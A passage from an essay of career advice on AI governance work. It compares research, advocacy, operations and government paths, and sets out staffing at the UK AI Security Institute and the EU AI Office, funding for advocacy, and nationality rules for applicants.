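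These replies are persuasive about managing technical researchers, but less so about running events, handling the press or lobbying legislators, where weak maths matters much less. The first commenter also conceded part of Clay's point. Recruiters know what MATS is and what doing well there looks like, and the commenter thought that two or three of four good hires might have been passed over if whoever read their CVs had not recognised what made them stand out.

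### Operations and the new applied tracks

Since Clay wrote, GovAI and IAPS have advertised fellowships for people who want to do something other than research. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* lists operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and policy engagement professionals among the roles most in demand. GovAI publishes no vacancy figures to support this and has an interest in attracting applicants to the track, but it works with many employers in the field.

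GovAI pays applied fellows £12,000 for three months in London. Past fellows have organised event series, planned outreach for an AI safety organisation and written policy memos. According to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*, fellows in that cohort chose their own projects with a mentor's help. For winter 2027, GovAI and partner organisations propose the projects, which should give fellows more direct contact with possible employers. GovAI sets no formal requirements but expects the strongest candidates to have relevant professional experience.

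The applied track at IAPS is for people from fields such as government, events or grantmaking, and for researchers who want to move into more practical work. Its fellows have run policy workshops and helped assess grant applications. Applicants undecided between the applied and research tracks could express interest in both. Neither organisation's advert gives a separate acceptance rate for the applied track, so applicants can't assume it is easier to get into.

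How much an operations applicant needs to know about AI safety depends on the job. Żurek separates "hard" operations, such as finance and law, from "soft" operations, such as managing programmes or talent. Organisations can usually hire from outside the field for hard operations, but for soft operations they want people who already know the field. Small organisations want some familiarity with it for almost any post.

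Żurek heard that many openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Her interviews and some unpublished data suggest that senior people, such as heads of operations and chiefs of staff, are especially scarce. Employers want candidates who are both experienced and committed to the mission, but mostly find people with only one of these qualities. Leaving such a post empty can hold an organisation back considerably, because a good head of operations may allow it to hire several more researchers.

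Some of this scarcity may come from where employers look. Żurek wrote that outside the AI safety community there were almost no pools of experienced field-builders, who recruit and train people for a field. When a commenter questioned this, she said that such people exist but are hard to find as a group. Another commenter remained unconvinced, arguing that environmental, labour and religious movements have done this work for decades and have tens of thousands of people in such roles. An experienced organiser from another movement might therefore do well to approach AI governance employers directly.

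One commenter on Clay's post had heard that organisations are reluctant to take on inexperienced operations staff. Another suggested this may be partly because poor operations work can harm an organisation, while weak research mostly wastes a mentor's time. Flynn's 2017 advice to consider operations is therefore much more useful to someone who has already run something than to a recent graduate.

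### Whether there are jobs to switch to

The main objection to telling rejected researchers to switch is that the other paths may have even fewer openings. Clay found over 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety, of which only three were for non-researchers, and none of those three accepted more than 2% of applicants. The applied tracks have added places since then, but not hundreds.

Advocacy jobs also depend on a small number of funders. Green-Lowe, who has made the most detailed case for hiring more advocates, warned in 2025 that CAIP would have to close if it did not find money within 30 days. *The moratorium fight continues*, an issue of the AI newsletter Transformer, reported that CAIP had closed for lack of funding, which ended the jobs of its ten advocates.

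CAIP's closure is limited evidence about whether funders will pay for advocacy. A former employee acknowledged that it had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and that two founding members had left early, but also thought that funders set too high a bar for advocacy. In the US, gifts to organisations set up mainly for political advocacy are not tax-deductible, and many foundations cannot make them. Money was still available for some advocacy groups. In the week that Transformer reported CAIP's closure, it also reported the launch of another, the Alliance for Secure AI.

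In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, Green-Lowe argues that donors could create a supply of advocates. He would double or triple the budgets of existing groups, pay headhunters about 20% of a new employee's salary, and train people to explain AI risks to non-technical audiences. He also wants funders to commit money for several years, because experienced political staff often have families and mortgages and won't leave a secure job for a six-month grant. These proposals are reasonable, but until donors and employers carry them out, the need for advocates doesn't guarantee that there will be jobs for them.

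Applicants should compare particular openings rather than whole careers. Even if the field would benefit from 100 more advocates, a researcher who leaves for an advocacy job adds little if an equally good candidate would have taken it. Someone with skills the employer could not otherwise find may add a lot, whatever the ratio of researchers to advocates.

### What favours each path

- Research makes most sense for someone whose finished work has impressed knowledgeable readers, who likes working alone for long periods, and who will take the results to officials or join an employer that expects this.
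- Advocacy suits people who enjoy persuading strangers and can work with politicians they disagree with. Political experience helps a great deal. So does an offer from a group with secure funding, or enough savings to survive its closure.
- For operations, the best candidates have already run finances, hiring or programmes well, preferably at a senior level, and would be content to stay in that work rather than use it as a way into research.
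- An applied fellowship is worth trying for someone with a useful professional skill but little knowledge of AI governance, or for a researcher who wants to test another kind of work before giving up a research career.

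## Government service and the job market since 2023

In 2017, Flynn advised people to take a government job and wait for researchers to work out what officials should do. By 2023, employers wanted people who could work that out straight away.

In June of that year Clarke published the results of interviews with a few people who hired for research organisations, think tanks and AI companies. All their organisations wanted staff for policy development, which means deciding what a government or company should do in enough detail for it to act. Demand was high because opportunities to get useful policies adopted had begun to arise more often. Few people could do the work, because it requires judging whether a policy would be good on balance and knowing how a particular ministry or company would carry it out.

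Think tanks and AI companies also wanted people to persuade colleagues and officials and help implement policies. But research organisations were still looking for researchers. GovAI wanted people who could set their own agenda and work with little supervision. Rethink Priorities hoped to hire for its work on computing power, AI companies, China and US regulation. Its growth had been held back by the lack of a research manager, but it had recently found one. Clarke's interviews therefore support moving towards practical research more than leaving research.

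Some interviewees thought junior researchers put too much effort into learning who was doing what in the field, which is easy to pick up. They wanted better writing and more factual knowledge, for example of how a government makes decisions, how companies train models or how the US came to regulate cybersecurity. This is in some tension with Barnes's later remark that many roles need a lot of context, although Barnes may have meant the field's arguments as well as its people and organisations. An applicant with a free month would probably do better to study one area of law than to memorise the field's organisations.

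The evidence from 2026 is thinner. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek mentioned unpublished data that pointed to a strong need for people who combine technical and policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators. Clarke had already heard of a need for technical people to work on model testing, information security, forecasting and AI hardware. Żurek's call for political operators goes further than Clarke's, but outsiders can't check the data behind it.

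Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, had the impression that there were too many junior policy researchers for the available jobs and too few senior ones to supervise them. He thought that growing government recruitment might create junior openings but would not relieve the shortage of senior people, because some of those best suited to senior government posts were already supervising researchers elsewhere (Brundage, 2024, *FAQs and General Advice on AI Policy Careers*).

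### How far government institutes have grown

Staff figures with dates are available for two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the EU AI Office. AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests advanced models but has no regulatory power. The EU AI Office enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

| Date | AISI, technical staff | EU AI Office, all staff |
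|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 23 | – |
| May 2024 | over 30 | about 60 |
| December 2024 | – | about 85 |
| August–September 2025 | about 90 | over 125 |
| 2026 | over 100 | over 140 |

The technical team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) has grown more than fourfold since February 2024. In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) aimed for 50 to 60 people by the end of that year. The team had over 30 people in May 2024, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). It had roughly tripled by August 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, and AISI now reports more than 100.

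AISI's total size is less clear. It said in August 2025 that it employed around 250 people, while an undated advert for a director there gives approximately 200. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the number at roughly 100, which may count only technical staff. It is therefore hard to tell whether openings for non-technical staff have grown since 2025. The government also has AI policy jobs outside the institute. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bhatti, 2024), a ministerial answer to Parliament, put the institute and the government's AI policy directorate together at roughly 200 officials.

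The EU AI Office started with about 60 existing Commission staff and planned to recruit 80 more (Kroet, 2024). It hoped to do so by the end of 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?* By autumn 2025 it had over 125 people and wanted another 35 before the new year, for a total of at least 160. In 2026 a Commission vice-president told the European Parliament that the office had "more than 140" staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The office therefore reached its original target of about 140 but probably missed the larger one.

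Even so, the office added about 80 people in two years, whereas GovAI hoped to add four to nine permanent researchers in 2026. But many of the office's staff don't enforce the AI Act. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024) counted only about 30 of the 85 staff working on implementing it in December 2024. Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted over 200. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported in summer 2026 that the two units responsible for enforcement had a total of 71 people. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) counted 36 in the unit that evaluates models.

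The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates that there will be about 40 more EU posts in 2027, if the budget allows, for technology specialists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals. Contracts last one year, or up to six with extensions. Applications closed on 8 September 2026, and successful applicants only enter a database that managers search when a post opens.

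Few of these posts suit a new graduate in politics or philosophy. The lawyers need at least two years' experience in fields such as EU digital law, and the paralegals need two years of relevant work. The closest match to governance research is a technical profile for people who do forecasting, scenario analysis and game-theoretic modelling of regulators and companies. Brundage's hope of junior openings has come true mainly for people with technical skills. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that tries to break models' safeguards, is a 25-year-old American who joined after Harvard.

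The US government has much less money for comparable work. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The New York Times reported that CAISI would receive about $10 million in 2026. The UK's AISI has £66 million a year, or about $88 million at the exchange rate the newspaper used, which is nearly nine times CAISI's funding.

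Federal jobs in general also became harder to get in 2025. President Trump froze hiring for most civilian posts on 20 January, and a month later ordered the end of the Presidential Management Fellows programme, a two-year route into the civil service for people with advanced degrees. Career guides that still recommend the programme are probably out of date.

British posts depend on politics too. In July 2026 a new government decided to disband the department that housed AISI, and Computer Weekly reported a warning in the House of Lords that the reorganisation could take 12 months. In October, HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Some of that may pay for computing power or grants, so the number of jobs it will fund is unclear.

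### New money and jobs with similar titles

Philanthropic money could create more jobs in nonprofits. In spring 2026, Żurek expected an Anthropic stock market listing to bring far more money into AI safety than the field was ready to manage. Anthropic went public that November, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

It takes time for donations to pay for new jobs. By one estimate that Żurek cites, only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety. They give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year but still leave promising projects unfunded because they lack the time to assess them. Grantmaking is therefore a possible job for some would-be researchers, though advisers disagree about when in a career to do it. 80,000 Hours thinks it usually follows years of work in a field, but Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly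 Open Philanthropy), said grantmaking was his first full-time AI safety job after graduate school.

AI companies also hire for policy roles, but much of their recruitment is for technical ones. An analysis that Żurek cites found that nearly half of AI companies' listings on the 80,000 Hours job board required information security skills.

Searches for "AI governance" jobs also turn up many posts at banks, hospitals and software firms. People in these jobs make sure that their employer's use of AI is lawful and well documented. They might keep a list of the systems in use, check them for bias and prepare for audits. This is a different career from studying how states should control advanced AI, so a surge in such adverts would not mean more research posts.

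Compliance work can still lead to a government job. The European Commission accepts lawyers whose experience comes from advising regulated companies, and one of its technical profiles is for people who audit AI systems. For someone with a law degree and no research offers, two years in corporate compliance may be better preparation for a Commission job than spending that time applying for fellowships.

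### The case for US government work

80,000 Hours recommends US government work to people suited to it, and says it may be their best way to have a social impact. The US has authority over the leading AI companies and important parts of the chip supply chain. Politicians can't master every subject, so they rely on staff they trust, and even fairly junior people can make a big difference. Chances to pass a policy also come and go quickly, and people already in government can use them.

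80,000 Hours uses the opioid epidemic to argue that getting policy details right matters. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, but deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because the laws mainly addressed prescriptions while illegally produced fentanyl drove the increase. This shows that popular support for regulation is not enough, but not that better staff would have written laws that anticipated fentanyl. AI also changes faster than the drug trade. The example supports sending capable people into government, but also lowering expectations of what they will achieve there.

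Its advice varies a great deal by type of job:

- **Congressional staff** can start in the office of a member who is active on AI and later move to a committee, where staff do more of the drafting. Nearly all these posts are partisan, and jobs with the majority party generally carry more influence.
- **Political appointees** in federal agencies help set direction, but almost always need ties to the president's party and leave when the administration changes.
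- **Civil servants** stay on between administrations. 80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step, because reaching a senior one takes so long.
- **State officials** face less competition, and states act faster than Washington, though a federal law could override what they do.

The warning about low-level civil service jobs matters most to people who expect very advanced AI soon, because someone who needs ten years to gain influence may gain it only after the main decisions have been made. People with experience outside government can often enter at a higher level. Fellowships are another way in, and 80,000 Hours counts them among the best. Examples include the Horizon Fellowship and TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices.

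The working conditions put many people off. 80,000 Hours warns of long hours, poor job security and high turnover, which often forces staff to rebuild relationships with new colleagues and bosses. It also describes a culture of networking and status in which good ideas are not enough, and says that 20 to 30 informational chats over coffee are not unusual for someone breaking into a new part of Washington. These warnings are especially relevant to people who chose research to avoid such conditions.

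Brundage notes that people in government get better information about what is feasible, but have less choice of subject and find it harder to publish, because readers may mistake their views for official policy. AISI keeps much of its research private. Someone who leaves after two years may therefore have learned a lot but have little public writing to show a think tank.

80,000 Hours rates the risk of accidental harm as higher in government than in most other AI governance careers. An official might tie AI safety to one political camp, reassure the public about risks that nobody is managing, or help to block a very beneficial technology. Governments are also slower to reverse a bad policy than a think tank is to correct a bad report. 80,000 Hours advises people to rule out actions that could do great damage, get training, learn from experienced colleagues and take on projects that match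 their abilities. This advice is sensible, but new staffers often can't tell which actions are dangerous, so having a good first boss matters more than working in a prestigious office.

### Who is allowed to apply

Nationality rules exclude many applicants before anyone looks at their work.

| Employer | Who can apply | Main location | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most US federal agencies | US citizens | Washington | Security clearance for some posts |
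| US Congress | US citizens, and green card holders for some posts | Washington | Nearly always partisan |
| AISI, technical posts | Almost all nationalities, with visa sponsorship | London | Vetting for some posts |
| AISI, other posts | People who meet UK civil service nationality rules | London | Vetting for some posts |
| EU AI Office | EU citizens | Brussels | Two EU languages |

US security clearances can take many months. Current use of illegal drugs generally disqualifies an applicant, including marijuana use in states that have legalised it. A past donation to one political party can also shut someone out of many jobs with the other.

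The British rules are looser for engineers than for policy staff. The AI Security Institute says its non-technical posts are open to Commonwealth citizens and people with settled status, among others. The more common levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, but an advert for a programme manager at the institute lists five years as normal, so the individual advert is the better guide for applicants.

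Government pay is modest by the standards of AI companies, where technical staff can earn millions. AISI pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000, and Transformer found EU AI Office salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax. Hiring in Brussels takes several months, and some candidates have accepted other jobs while they waited. Turning down a firm offer to wait for the result of an EU application would be unwise.

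### The same advice for two applicants

Suppose Erin and Rafael each have a master's degree in public policy, a well-received paper on export controls for AI chips, and rejections from five research fellowships. A careers adviser tells both to look for work in the US government. Erin is a US citizen who would happily move to Washington. Rafael is a Brazilian citizen studying in the US on a student visa.

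This is good advice for Erin if she likes working with people and can accept a partisan job. Her paper shows that she knows a subject Congress cares about. She could apply to the Horizon Fellowship and to the offices of members who work on AI, including new members, who will need staff when the next Congress begins in January 2027. She should choose a party she can honestly work for and keep enough savings to support herself if she loses her job after an election. If the job ends, she can look for work at a think tank or a government contractor such as RAND, as many people do between government posts.

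Rafael could follow the same advice for a year without success. He isn't eligible for most federal jobs or for the EU AI Office, and he doesn't have the green card that some congressional posts accept. AISI would consider him for a technical post, but a paper on export controls doesn't show that he can test models, and Brazilian citizenship alone doesn't qualify him for its other posts. His best options are probably US think tanks, many of which accept non-citizens, research programmes that allow remote work, and the Brazilian government. Five rejections are therefore a stronger reason for Erin to turn to government than for Rafael to leave research.

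A second passport could greatly widen his options. With Italian citizenship and the required languages, he could apply to the European Commission, although its technical and legal posts would still require more than a policy degree. If he were Indian rather than Brazilian, he would be eligible as a Commonwealth citizen for AISI's policy and operations posts, at least those whose vetting doesn't require years of residence in Britain.
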